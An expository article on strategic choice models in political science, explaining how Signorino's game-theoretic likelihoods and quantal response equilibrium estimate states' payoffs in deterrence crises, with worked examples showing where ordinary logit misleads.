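# Strategic choice models in political science: estimating players' payoffs from observed moves

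## Games, payoffs and likelihoods

Strategic choice models are statistical models of decisions that depend on what somebody else will do next, such as whether to attack a neighbour, defend an ally, bet against a currency or run for office. Each model treats a political event as one play of a game. The analyst observes the moves, along with measured circumstances such as troop numbers or trade, and uses them to estimate how much each player valued each outcome. Unlike ordinary regressions, these models derive the probabilities of outcomes from a game. *Estimating Extensive Form Games in R* (Kenkel and Signorino, 2014) defines them as models whose outcome probabilities correspond to the equilibrium of an underlying game. The approach combines game theory with the statistics of discrete choice. Curtis Signorino, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, introduced it in *Strategic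 Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* (1999), mainly to study war.

### The deterrence game

Two states, A and B, are in dispute. A moves first and either attacks or leaves the status quo (SQ) in place, which ends the game. If A attacks, B chooses between backing down (BD), which gives A what it wanted, and standing firm (SF), which means war. Game theorists call such a tree of moves an extensive-form game. In *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models*, Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) believed this to be the simplest possible strategic model, because only A has to predict what the other player will do. B sees A's move before choosing. In *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar (2006) used the same tree for crises in which a defender tries to deter an attack on an ally after both sides have made threats.

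Each player attaches a payoff, a number for how much it values an outcome, to the ways the game can end. Suppose that A values the status quo at 0, a B that backs down at 2, and war at −2:

U_A(SQ) = 0, U_A(BD) = 2, U_A(SF) = −2.

For B, only the gap between its two options matters. Let standing firm be worth slightly more to B than backing down:

U_B(SF) − U_B(BD) = 0.5.

B's payoff for the status quo does not enter at all, since B never gets to choose between the status quo and anything else.

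Backward induction solves the game from its last move to its first. At the last move, B stands firm because its payoff from doing so is 0.5 higher than its payoff from backing down. A foresees this, so it expects −2 from attacking, which would lead to war, and 0 from leaving B alone. It therefore leaves B alone, and the solution is the status quo with certainty. If the difference in B's payoffs were −0.5, B would back down, and A, foreseeing that, would attack and receive 2. With these payoffs, A attacks only when it knows that B will back down, so war occurs in neither case.

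This solution is sound as theory but almost useless for statistics, because it gives SQ a probability of one and the other two outcomes a probability of zero. Suppose a historian has records of a thousand such disputes, and A attacked in one of them. Under this solution, the probability of the whole set of records is 1^999 × 0 = 0. Changing the payoffs does not help. If B's gap becomes negative, the one attack has probability one, but the 999 cases without an attack have probability zero. Every set of payoffs gives the records a probability of zero, so the analyst cannot even say that one set comes closer than another.

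Letting payoffs vary with each dispute's circumstances reduces the problem but does not solve it, because a single wrong prediction still makes the likelihood zero. Signorino (2003), in *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models*, points out that an analyst could still count how often the predicted outcome matches the recorded one. But the usual estimates and significance tests require a model that gives every outcome a positive probability, which a count of matches does not provide.

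### Random utility, logit and probit

Psychologists had been modeling the missing randomness for decades. In the 1920s L. L. Thurstone, and later R. Duncan Luce, studied how people judge which of two lights or sounds is stronger. People nearly always answered correctly when the difference was large, but their answers varied when it was small. The economist Daniel McFadden later recalled in the transport magazine ACCESS how he drew on Thurstone, Luce and Jacob Marschak to turn this idea into a practical method for studying choices among separate alternatives.

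The method starts by splitting a payoff into two parts. The first, U, is the part that the analyst can describe with measured variables. The second, ε, is the disturbance, the part that the analyst does not observe. The decision maker acts on the sum of the two:

U*(option) = U(option) + ε.

A decision maker facing options 1 and 2 picks option 1 when U(1) + ε₁ is larger than U(2) + ε₂, or equivalently when ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than U(1) − U(2). The analyst knows or can estimate U(1) − U(2), but knows only the distribution of ε₂ − ε₁. The analyst therefore can't say for certain which option the decision maker will pick, but can say how likely each one is.

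What formula results depends on the distribution that the analyst assumes for the disturbances. Normal disturbances produce probit:

Pr(option 1) = Φ[(U(1) − U(2)) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two disturbances and σ₁₂ is their covariance. Disturbances from the type 1 extreme value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, produce logit:

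Pr(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(U(1) − U(2))]).

According to Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), McFadden proved in 1974 that the converse also holds, so that logit choice probabilities imply extreme value disturbances. In practice, probit and logit give nearly the same answers. For B's decision to stand firm, where the payoff gap is 0.5, probit with independent disturbances of variance 1 gives a probability of Φ(0.5/√2), or about 0.64, and logit gives about 0.62. B therefore backs down in more than a third of cases, although its measured payoffs favour standing firm. That share falls towards zero, the backward induction result, as the disturbances shrink, and rises towards one half as they grow.

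The payoff gap is usually a weighted sum of variables, and analysts estimate the model by finding the weights. To do this, they use the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model, written as a function of the weights. In maximum likelihood estimation, they choose the weights that make the likelihood largest.

Suppose that A has attacked in twenty crises and B must respond. B stands firm in eight of the ten crises where it has the stronger army and in four of the ten where it has the weaker one. B's payoff gap is β₀ + β₁x, where x is 1 if B is stronger and 0 otherwise. For any values of β₀ and β₁, logit gives the probability of B's observed response in each crisis, and the product of the twenty probabilities is the likelihood. Because this product is tiny, analysts add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. With both weights at zero, every response has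 a probability of 0.5 and the log-likelihood is −13.86. Adjusting β₀ alone, so that B always stands firm with probability 0.6, raises it to −13.46. The maximum, −11.73, comes at β₀ = −0.41 and β₁ = 1.79, where B has a 40% chance of standing firm when weaker and an 80% chance when stronger. The data are between five and six times as probable under these weights as under the best model that ignores military strength.

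Probit on the same twenty crises gives the same 40% and 80%, but with weights of −0.25 and 1.09. Both sets of weights are valid. They differ because they express payoffs in units of the noise, and the two formulas set the size of that unit differently.

### Testing theories of war in the 1980s and 1990s

By then political scientists had plenty of theory about deterrence, some of it in explicit games, and they usually tested it with logit or probit. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, built an expected-utility model of a defender protecting another state and tested it on 54 cases between 1900 and 1980. Deterrence tended to succeed where the defender had close economic and political ties to the threatened state and a favourable local military balance, and a formal alliance made no systematic difference. Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, used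 probit to test hypotheses about military strength and bargaining behaviour on 58 cases. Even when the theory was an explicit game, researchers usually did not build the game into the statistical model. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, derived hypotheses from a model of a crisis with private information and evaluated them on Huth and Russett's 58 cases.

The usual hypothesis was that war becomes less likely as the balance of forces shifts towards the defender, and the usual outcome variable was war or no war. That coding puts cases where B backed down in the same category as cases where A never attacked.

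Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman tested their international interaction game against data in *War and Reason* (1992). The game was one of the most widely cited theories of conflict, but they had tested its most developed version on only 707 dyad-years (a dyad-year is one pair of states in one year), all from Europe. Bennett and Stam (2000), in *A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game*, extended the test to the whole international system from 1816 to 1984. *A universal test of an expected utility theory of war*, also by Bennett and Stam, explains that they entered the game's equilibria as explanatory variables in a multinomial logit, a logit for more than two outcomes, and found that the equilibria correlated with states' later behaviour. Solving a game requires payoffs, so researchers who use this method must choose their values before running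 the regression. The regression can then test whether the predicted equilibria correlate with behaviour, but it cannot revise the payoffs that produced them.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Random utility describes one person choosing alone. In a game, if B's choice is partly random, A should allow for that, and if A's choice is partly random too, then in many games B should allow for it in turn. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined an equilibrium for such players in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995), which covers games where players move simultaneously. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player chooses better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always choose the best one, and each player's beliefs about the others match how the others actually behave.

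Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, illustrate this with a choice between two locations, one of which gets crowded. In a numerical version of their example, location 2 always pays 0.5, and location 1 pays 5/3 minus p, where p is the probability that the other player goes there too. Even if the other player is certain to go there, location 1 pays 2/3, which is more than 0.5. Two players who maximized their payoffs perfectly would therefore both choose location 1 every time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own.

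Suppose both players now follow Luce's rule, choosing each option with probability equal to its share of the total payoff. If each is certain the other will be at location 1, the payoffs are 2/3 for location 1 and 1/2 for the other option. Each then chooses location 1 only 57% of the time, so the expectation was wrong. If each instead expects the other to be there with probability 2/3, the payoffs are 1 and 0.5, and Luce's rule gives a probability of exactly 2/3. This matches the expectation, so it is the QRE.

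Luce's rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, so applications mostly use the logit form:

Pr(action j) = exp(λu_j) / Σ_k exp(λu_k).

Here u_j is the expected payoff of action j, given how the other players behave, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the player's possible actions. The parameter λ, called precision, measures how sharply a player responds to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely. For B's gap of 0.5 in the deterrence game, λ = 0.2 gives a 52% chance of standing firm, λ = 2 gives 73%, and λ = 20 gives practically 100%. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that as the noise vanishes, QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium. At any finite λ, every action has a positive probability. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, count this as an attraction of the model because no recorded move can drive the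 likelihood to zero. The noiseless deterrence game was useless because a recorded move could do so.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended the idea to game trees. They modeled each of a player's decision points as controlled by a separate agent. Each agent chooses with noise and expects noise from every agent who moves later, including those who act for the same player.

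One of their tests was the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot of money or pass it to the other. Taking ends the game and gives the taker the larger share. Backward induction implies that the first player should take immediately, but laboratory subjects rarely do. The table gives the results for a four-move version, using the corrected figures from McKelvey and Palfrey (2015), *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games*.

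| Move | Plays that reached it | Share who took | Share under the fitted logit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | 7.1% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 261 | 38.3% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 161 | 64.4% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 57 | 75.4% | 93.8% |

The right-hand column comes from a single estimated parameter, λ = 1.70. The log-likelihood is −424.9, against −527.0 for coin tosses at every move. That is a large gain for one parameter, and the model reproduces the steady rise in taking. At the first move of the four-move game, though, it predicts more than three times the observed rate of taking. Adding a second parameter lowered that prediction to 8.5%. The one-parameter model does far worse at the first move of a six-move version, where it predicts 23.6% taking and only 0.7% was observed. The six-move game also needed a different λ, 0.61, so a researcher cannot estimate precision in one game and carry it over to the next.

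*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok 2007) raised a more basic objection by proving that QRE in its general form can fit any behaviour in any simultaneous-move game. General QRE allows the disturbances to have different distributions for different options. Suppose that one option pays 1 and another pays 2. The better option has no disturbance, and the worse one has a disturbance of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. That disturbance averages zero, as the theory requires, yet the worse option is chosen 90% of the time. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work almost always assumes independent and identically distributed disturbances, and that under this assumption the option with the higher expected payoff must be chosen more often. The reply seems right, but it means that the power to reject the model comes partly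 from an assumption about the unobserved part of the payoffs, as it does in ordinary logit and probit.

In laboratory experiments, the rest of the payoffs are known because the experimenter sets them and pays them in cash, so only the noise has to be estimated. Signorino surveyed these equilibrium models in 2003 and found that, apart from his own work, researchers had applied them only in this way, holding payoffs constant and estimating the noise.

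Unlike an experimenter, a historian of crises has to estimate the payoffs, because nobody knows, for example, what Berlin was worth to Moscow in 1948. The analyst cannot estimate λ and the payoffs separately, because they enter the formula only as a product. As Bland and Turocy show, doubling every payoff and halving λ leaves every choice probability unchanged. An analyst with field data therefore has to reverse the laboratory procedure, fixing the size of the noise by convention and estimating the payoffs from the recorded moves.

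## 1999: a likelihood derived from the game tree

Signorino made this reversal in his 1999 article. He kept McKelvey and Palfrey's equilibrium for game trees but replaced the monetary payoffs used in experiments with payoffs built from measured variables.

Economists had already estimated payoffs from observed moves in other small games. Paul Bjorn and Quang Vuong did so in 1984 for labour force participation, where one spouse's decision to work can depend on the other's. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss addressed the general problem in *Empirical Models of Discrete Games* (1991). Signorino cited both papers.

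### From the tree to the probabilities

In 2003 Signorino described the method as a recipe. The analyst specifies the theoretical model, adds a source of randomness if the model has none, derives the probabilities of the observed actions or outcomes, and uses them to build a likelihood. The deterrence game is small enough to work through in full.

The tree fixes who moves when. The analyst then writes each payoff as a weighted sum of measured variables, for example:

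U_A(SQ) = 0

U_A(BD) = β₀ + β₁ · territory

U_A(SF) = β₂ + β₃ · balance

U_B(SF) − U_B(BD) = γ₀ + γ₁ · ally

Here *territory* is the value of the disputed land, *balance* is A's share of the two sides' troops, and *ally* is 1 if B has an ally and 0 otherwise. The status quo has a payoff of zero as a reference point, since only differences between payoffs affect choices. The β's and γ's are the unknown weights.

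Each choice of which variables enter which payoff is a theoretical claim. In this specification, A has no direct interest in whether B has an ally. If γ₁ is positive, A still attacks allied states less often because they are more likely to fight back. A regression of attacks on alliances would show the correlation, but it couldn't separate A's expectations about B from A's dislike of fighting a coalition.

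In the 1999 model, the disturbances attach to actions at the moment a player chooses. Signorino calls this agent error, meaning that a player may misjudge what an action is worth or carry out a decision badly. Each player knows its own disturbance, and everyone else, including the analyst, knows only the distribution it comes from. When A looks ahead to B's move, it therefore can't tell what B will do, but like the analyst it can work out how likely B is to stand firm. Signorino and Yilmaz made the same assumption in their analysis of the deterrence game and said they did so for mathematical convenience. Other assumptions about where the randomness comes from can lead to different formulas.

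With independent type 1 extreme value disturbances, the probabilities are logistic. The derivation starts at the last move, where B's probability of standing firm is an ordinary logit:

p_B = 1 / (1 + exp[−(U_B(SF) − U_B(BD))]).

A uses p_B to calculate what an attack is worth on average:

E_A = p_B · U_A(SF) + (1 − p_B) · U_A(BD).

It then compares this with the status quo, again with noise:

p_A = 1 / (1 + exp[−(E_A − U_A(SQ))]).

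The formula for A's move contains p_B, itself a logistic curve, so B's variables affect A's behaviour through one S-shaped curve inside another, weighted by how much A stands to win or lose. No weighted sum of the same variables reproduces that relationship exactly.

The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along the path that leads to it:

Pr(SQ) = 1 − p_A

Pr(BD) = p_A · (1 − p_B)

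Pr(SF) = p_A · p_B

Multiplying the probabilities is valid because the two disturbances are independent and A can't see B's. If A knew something about B's resolve that the analyst did not, A would attack more often when B was about to give way, and the simple product would be wrong.

Take the payoffs from the earlier example: 0, 2 and −2 for A, and a gain of 0.5 to B from standing firm. B stands firm with probability 0.62. An attack is therefore worth 0.62 × (−2) + 0.38 × 2 = −0.49 to A, and A attacks with probability 0.38. The outcome probabilities are 0.62 for the status quo, 0.14 for B backing down and 0.24 for war. Without noise, the same payoffs made the status quo certain. (Normal disturbances of variance one, which turn the model into a strategic probit, give 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22.)

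The table shows how the outcome probabilities change with B's resolve, which is easy to miss from the formulas. It holds A's payoffs fixed and varies only B's gain from standing firm.

| B's gain from standing firm | p_B | A's expected payoff from attacking | p_A | Status quo | B backs down | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
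| 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.49 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | −1.27 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

As B's resolve increases, the probability of war rises and then falls. War is unlikely when B's resolve is very low because B seldom fights back, and when it is very high because A seldom attacks. With these payoffs, war is most likely, at 25%, when B is indifferent between its two options. Past that point, further resolve prevents more wars by deterring A than it causes by making B more likely to fight. Even if B were certain to fight, A would still attack 12% of the time because A's own choice is noisy, so the probability of war falls only to 12%.

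Game theorists call a prediction about how behaviour changes when one variable changes a comparative static. Signorino and Yilmaz built their version of the deterrence game so that each player's probability of each move only rises or only falls as any one variable increases. The probability of war can still rise over part of a variable's range and fall over the rest, because it is the product of two probabilities that move in opposite directions. The claim that more resolute defenders have fewer wars is false in the upper half of the table and true in the lower half, although A and B follow the same rules throughout.

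The shape of the tree also matters more here than in ordinary game theory. McKelvey and Palfrey found that their equilibrium violates the invariance principle, which holds that two trees giving players the same strategies and payoffs should lead to the same behaviour. Suppose A can attack by land or by sea, and either is worth −0.49. If A first decides whether to attack and then how, it attacks 38% of the time, as before. If A chooses from a single menu of peace, land attack and sea attack, it attacks 55% of the time, because there are now two chances for noise to make an attack look best. Two analysts who draw the same crisis differently will therefore estimate different payoffs from the same records, and it is seldom clear from the records which drawing is right.

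### The likelihood

Each dispute has its own values of the variables, and so its own p_A and p_B. Let y_SQ, y_BD and y_SF equal 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other two. The log-likelihood, summed over all disputes, is

ln L = Σ [y_SQ · ln(1 − p_A) + y_BD · ln(p_A(1 − p_B)) + y_SF · ln(p_A · p_B)].

Signorino noted in 2003 that multinomial logit has a likelihood of exactly this form. Multinomial logit gives each outcome its own weighted sum, as if one decision maker were choosing among three items on a list, whereas the strategic model derives the outcome probabilities from the game tree. If the tree contains just one player choosing once between two options, the same construction gives ordinary logit.

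Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the terms can be regrouped by player:

ln L = Σ over all disputes [a · ln p_A + (1 − a) · ln(1 − p_A)] + Σ over attacks [s · ln p_B + (1 − s) · ln(1 − p_B)],

where a is 1 if A attacked and s is 1 if B stood firm. This looks like two separate logits, one for each player, and it would be if p_A did not depend on p_B. Since it does, any change in γ₁ changes both sums. A's moves are evidence about B's payoffs, even in disputes where A held back and B never had to choose. Econometricians call the joint estimation of all players' payoffs from a single likelihood full-information maximum likelihood (FIML).

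A made-up data set of 2,000 disputes shows how to estimate payoffs from counts of observed moves. B has an ally in half of the disputes.

| | Status quo | B backs down | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has no ally | 284 | 523 | 193 |
| B has an ally | 781 | 40 | 179 |

The model predicts these counts if A's payoffs are 2 and −2 and an ally raises B's gain from standing firm from −1 to 1.5. An analyst can recover those values from the counts alone.

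B's payoffs come first. Defenders without an ally stood firm 193 times and backed down 523 times. The logarithm of 193/523 is −1.00, which is γ₀. For defenders with an ally, the logarithm of 179/40 is 1.50, so an ally adds 2.50. A's expected payoffs follow in the same way from how often it attacked: ln(716/284) = 0.92 against defenders without an ally and ln(219/781) = −1.27 against defenders with one. Each of these expected payoffs is an average of the same two unknowns, weighted by how often B stood firm:

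0.73 · U_A(BD) + 0.27 · U_A(SF) = 0.92

0.18 · U_A(BD) + 0.82 · U_A(SF) = −1.27

The solution is U_A(BD) = 2 and U_A(SF) = −2. The calculation assumes that an ally changes B's behaviour but not A's payoffs. If allies also reduced A's payoff from war, there would be five unknowns but only four independent frequencies.

With real data, hardly any two disputes have the same values of every variable, so nobody can do this by hand. A computer starts from guessed weights, calculates p_B and then p_A for every dispute, adds up the log-likelihood, and adjusts the weights until no change improves the fit. The usual statistical tests then apply. In the made-up data, the full model has a log-likelihood of −1,643.7, against −2,010.5 for a model in which allies have no effect on B's payoffs. The difference is overwhelming evidence that allies affect those payoffs. Signorino's publications page at the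 University of Rochester includes STRAT, a program he released in 2001 for estimating such models, and an erratum to the printed 1999 article.

The analyst can build a likelihood even when the data do not record every outcome. If they record only A's moves, the probabilities are p_A and 1 − p_A. If they record only whether war occurred, the probabilities are p_A · p_B and 1 − p_A · p_B. When several paths lead to the same outcome, the analyst adds their probabilities. Coarser data contain less information, though. In the made-up disputes, data that recorded only war or no war would give two frequencies, too few to recover four unknown payoffs. The method also requires every path through the game to end, so in its 2003 form it excluded an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

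### The comparison with logit

The made-up disputes also show that an ordinary regression can miss the effects of an ally. In the model that produced the data, an ally raises the chance that B stands firm from 27% to 82% and cuts the chance of an attack from 72% to 22%. These two effects happen to nearly cancel in the count of wars, so war broke out in 19.3% of the disputes without an ally and 17.9% of those with one. A logit of war on alliances gives a coefficient of −0.09 with a standard error of 0.12, which researchers would usually take to mean that allies have no effect.

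Signorino tested logit with a Monte Carlo analysis, which generates artificial data from a known process and checks whether a statistical method recovers that process. He derived the strategic model for a simple crisis and applied logit to simulated data. The logit estimates led to wrong substantive interpretations, and the fitted probabilities could be far from the true ones. Signorino and Yilmaz later described some of those inferences as completely opposite to the process that had generated the data.

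Signorino generated the data from the strategic model, so the simulation shows how badly logit can do if that model is true. It is not evidence that real governments behave like the simulated ones. It also didn't establish how common the problem was, since the errors depended on the values he chose. Signorino and Yilmaz called the 1999 analysis a warning that the misspecification exists, and said it didn't yet show when the damage would be mild or severe.

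### Re-estimating the game in *War and Reason*

To study real wars, Signorino returned to Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's international interaction game. It is much larger than the deterrence game, with eight outcomes and paths of up to five moves. State A first decides whether to make a demand, and then state B decides whether to make one. If neither does, the status quo continues. If only one does, the other acquiesces. If both do, they are in a crisis, and A decides whether to use force. If A uses force, B either capitulates or fights back. If A does not, B decides whether to use force. If B does, A either capitulates or fights back, and if B does not, the two negotiate.

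In this tree, the probability of a war that A starts is the product of four move probabilities, and the probability of a war that B starts is the product of five. Each move probability depends on everything that might follow the move. When A decides at its opening move whether to make a demand, it has to weigh the chance that B gives in, the chance of a crisis, and the chance of each way the crisis could end. An analyst who knows that a war occurred but not who started it adds the two products.

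Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's game has two players and eight outcomes, and therefore sixteen payoffs. They had calculated these from indicators, mainly the two states' relative power and the similarity of their alliances. Signorino derived a statistical model from the game itself and concluded that there is "at best modest empirical support" for their model.

That is a much less favorable verdict than the one in *War and Reason*, and later tests fell somewhere in between. In their worldwide data, Bennett and Stam found support among politically relevant dyads (roughly, pairs of states that share a border or include a major power), but the relationship was less clear among all pairs of states. Part of the gap between their verdict and Signorino's may come from the method. A multinomial logit with predicted equilibria as explanatory variables estimates a separate coefficient for each equilibrium,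 so a prediction can improve the fit even when the predicted outcome rarely happens. When the probabilities have to come from the game itself, there are no such coefficients to compensate for a poor prediction.

A weak fit also has several possible causes, including a wrong game tree and variables that measure payoffs poorly. Signorino had reason to suspect the measures, because in the same year he and Jeffrey Ritter criticized the standard index of alliance similarity in *Tau-b or Not Tau-b* and proposed a replacement, the S score. The 1999 method can't fully separate these explanations because it assumes the tree is right when it estimates payoffs.

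A political scientist at the University at Buffalo made this point on the blog Duck of Minerva about a later book by Bennett and Stam, *The Behavioral Origins of War*. They had found that the game's variables predicted behaviour reasonably well in Europe and somewhat less well in the Middle East and Asia. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was less common where the game predicted war than where it did not. Bennett and Stam concluded that the game assumes distinctly Western preferences. But the post argued that inferring preferences from a failed prediction requires assuming that leaders everywhere were playing precisely this game. The two regions where it failed had fewer than half as many interstate wars as Europe, and their risk of civil war was far higher than their risk of war with another state. Leaders there may have been playing a different game, one that included domestic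 opponents.

The objection seems right, and it applies to estimated payoffs at least as much as to assumed ones. Suppose that governments in some region avoid foreign wars because they fear a coup while the army is away. An analyst who fits the deterrence game to their disputes will find that they rarely attack. In the model, this can only mean that war is very bad for A or that A gains little when B backs down. Maximum likelihood estimation will produce the best-fitting mixture of the two. The estimates will look like preferences about foreign policy, and the output will contain no sign that the governments feared a coup.

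### Smith's parallel attempt

Alastair Smith was working on the same problem. Signorino cited Smith's 1997 conference paper *Political Selection*, on strategic choice and crisis escalation. In 1999 Smith published *Testing Theories of Strategic Choice*, which also used crisis escalation as its example. Smith and Signorino both objected that researchers were testing strategic theories with statistical models that left out strategic behavior.

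Smith treated it as a censored-data problem. The analyst sees how B responds only when A attacks, and A does not pick its targets at random. Suppose half of all defenders are resolute and stand firm 90% of the time, while the rest do so 30% of the time. The analyst can't tell them apart, but A has some idea which are which and attacks 10% of the resolute ones and 60% of the others. The average chance of standing firm is 60% across all defenders but 39% among those A attacks, so a regression on the attacked cases alone would greatly understate how likely defenders in general are to stand firm.

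This bias can't arise in Signorino's 1999 model. A knows nothing about B's disturbance, so defenders with the same measured variables are equally likely to stand firm whether A attacks them or not. A's expected payoff connects the two decisions because it depends on B's probability of standing firm. Smith's estimator, a strategically censored discrete choice model, corrects for how strategic behaviour selects the sample. It does not derive every outcome probability from the payoffs on a game tree, so it is less suited to estimating how much each side valued each outcome.

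A real crisis could easily involve both mechanisms, with A calculating B's likely response from public facts and also knowing a few things that no data set contains. *Strategy and Selection in International Relations* (Signorino 2002) examines how the two kinds of model are related. It analyses a version of the strategic model in which the players' disturbances can be correlated, as in a selection model, while A still calculates its expected payoff from B's probable response.

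## 2002 to 2014: what separate regressions and selection models get wrong

Signorino's 1999 simulation showed that logit could misrepresent strategic behaviour, but it did not explain why this happened or when it would matter. Signorino and Yilmaz addressed both questions for the deterrence game. They concluded that the regression omits relevant variables even if the data set is complete, because it leaves out products and powers of the variables the analyst has already included.

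### What a linear regression leaves out

A typical logit of A's decision to attack multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. It therefore assumes that each variable shifts A's inclination to attack by a fixed amount, whatever the values of the others. Signorino and Yilmaz compare the model to a straitjacket for this reason, although many researchers think of it as a neutral starting point that imposes little on the data.

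Their version of the game has one variable for each payoff that matters:

U_A(SQ) = 0

U_A(BD) = β₁x₁

U_A(SF) = β₂x₂

U_B(SF) − U_B(BD) = γz

Here x₁ could be the value of the disputed land, x₂ some measure of how well A would do in a war, and z a measure of B's resolve. A attacks when its expected payoff, plus noise, is greater than zero:

(1 − p_B) · β₁x₁ + p_B · β₂x₂ + ε > 0,

where p_B is B's probability of standing firm, a logistic curve in γz. The usual regression replaces the left-hand side with b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃z + ε. In the regression z has a term of its own. In the game z matters to A only through p_B, which multiplies A's payoffs.

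To compare the two, Signorino and Yilmaz use a Taylor series, which rewrites a curve near some point as its height there, plus its slope times the distance from the point, plus terms in the square and higher powers of the distance. Taking the curve for p_B at the average resolve, z̄, and keeping only the height and the slope gives

p_B ≈ p̄ + p̄(1 − p̄)γ(z − z̄),

where p̄ is B's probability of standing firm at average resolve. Put this into A's decision, and A's inclination to attack becomes

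(1 − p̄)β₁x₁ + p̄β₂x₂ + p̄(1 − p̄)γ(z − z̄)(β₂x₂ − β₁x₁) + ε.

The third term multiplies z by x₁ and by x₂, and the linear regression has no place for such products. What does it do with them? Split x₁ and x₂ into their averages, x̄₁ and x̄₂, and each dispute's deviation from those averages. The part of the third term that contains only the averages is an ordinary linear term in z, so the regression picks it up. The part that multiplies one deviation by another goes into the disturbance. Apart from a common scale factor, the weights that logit estimates are therefore:

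- on x₁: (1 − p̄)β₁
- on x₂: p̄β₂
- on z: p̄(1 − p̄)γ(β₂x̄₂ − β₁x̄₁)

The weights on A's own variables have the right signs, but they are not A's valuations. The weight on x₁ is the value A puts on the land multiplied by the chance that B hands it over.

The weight on z depends on how A's average payoff from war compares with its average payoff from a concession. If the two averages are equal, the weight is zero, however strongly z affects B and however carefully A watches B. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that β₁ and γ are 1 and that war is always worth zero to A. In half of the disputes A values a concession at 2, and in the other half at −2, perhaps because the land would cost more to hold than it is worth. B's resolve, z, is either −2 or 2. The game then gives these probabilities of attack:

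| A's payoff if B backs down | B irresolute (z = −2) | B resolute (z = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 56% |
| −2 | 15% | 44% |
| All disputes, half of each kind | 50% | 50% |

Resolve deters an A that wants the concession but draws in an A that does not. A logit of attacks on x₁ and z would show no effect of resolve. If A wanted the concession in three quarters of the disputes, resolve would seem to lower the chance of attack from 68% to 53%. If A wanted it in only a quarter, resolve would seem to raise the chance from 32% to 47%. Both players follow the same rules in all three samples, so two researchers studying different regions could get opposite signs for the same variable.

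Signorino and Yilmaz say that logit gives z the opposite of its true effect whenever A's average payoff from a concession is higher than its average payoff from war. This is right if the analyst reads the coefficient as an estimate of γ, the effect of z on B's payoffs, but it seems too strong as a description of A's behaviour. Most attackers presumably would rather win without a fight, and a resolute B deters them, so a negative coefficient correctly describes most disputes in such a sample. It is wrong for the disputes in which A would rather fight than receive a concession.

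An ordinary linear logit of A's decision is correctly specified in one case, when γ is zero. B then chooses each response with probability ½ whatever the circumstances, so A has nothing to anticipate, and A's inclination to attack becomes ½β₁x₁ + ½β₂x₂ + ε.

In every other case, the leftover products in the disturbance distort the estimates. If the explanatory variables are correlated with each other, they are also correlated with the new disturbance, so the estimates are biased and converge on the wrong values even as the sample grows. Even if the variables are unrelated, the leftover products add noise, and because logit fixes the size of the noise by convention, every coefficient shrinks.

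Signorino and Yilmaz checked this reasoning with a simulation. They generated 2,000 disputes from the deterrence game, set all three true weights to 1, and drew the three variables uniformly between −2 and 2. They repeated this 2,000 times. Because every variable averages zero, the formulas imply weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The leftover products raise the variance of the disturbance from 3.29 to about 3.51, which shrinks 0.5 to 0.48. The logit estimates averaged 0.49, 0.49 and 0.00. The strategic model's estimates averaged 1, as expected, because that model generated the data.

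The fitted probabilities were also wrong. In a version of the simulation where the variables ranged from −10 to 10, the logit probability of attack differed from the true one by more than 0.4 in places. The logit is wrong, for instance, when B is almost certain to stand firm and war is worth the same to A as the status quo. A then attacks about half the time, however much it would value a concession, but the logit probability keeps rising with that value.

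Analysts often know only whether war occurred, and then the gap between game and regression widens. Write g for B's payoff gap and E_A for A's expected payoff from attacking. With logistic choices and a status quo worth zero, the logarithm of the odds of war is

E_A + g − ln(1 + e^g + e^(E_A)).

This expression cannot be written as a weighted sum of x₁, x₂ and z. Signorino and Yilmaz derived the equivalent formula partly to criticise a common kind of study, which used multinomial logit and treated a pair of states as one decision maker choosing among outcomes such as peace, crisis and war. The game can be rewritten that way, but the imaginary decision maker's "payoffs" are then complicated mixtures of both states' payoffs, whereas the published studies had all assumed that the decision maker's payoffs were linear.

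### Hypotheses that point in one direction

The same problem affects how researchers write hypotheses. A typical article in international relations lists several, such as that strength makes a nation more likely to go to war and that democracy makes it less likely. Under each one, the probability of war moves in a single direction as a variable increases, whatever the values of the other variables. Signorino and Yilmaz call such a relationship unconditionally monotonic. They accept that the ordinary linear specification is appropriate if every relationship in a theory is of this kind.

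Their counterexample keeps the two variables but changes how they affect war. Suppose that democracy always makes war less likely, but that strength makes war less likely for democracies and more likely for autocracies. The effect of strength is then conditionally monotonic, because its direction depends on the type of regime. Or suppose that war is fairly likely for autocracies, most likely for half-democratic regimes and least likely for full democracies. The relationship between war and democracy is then not monotonic, even with everything else held fixed.

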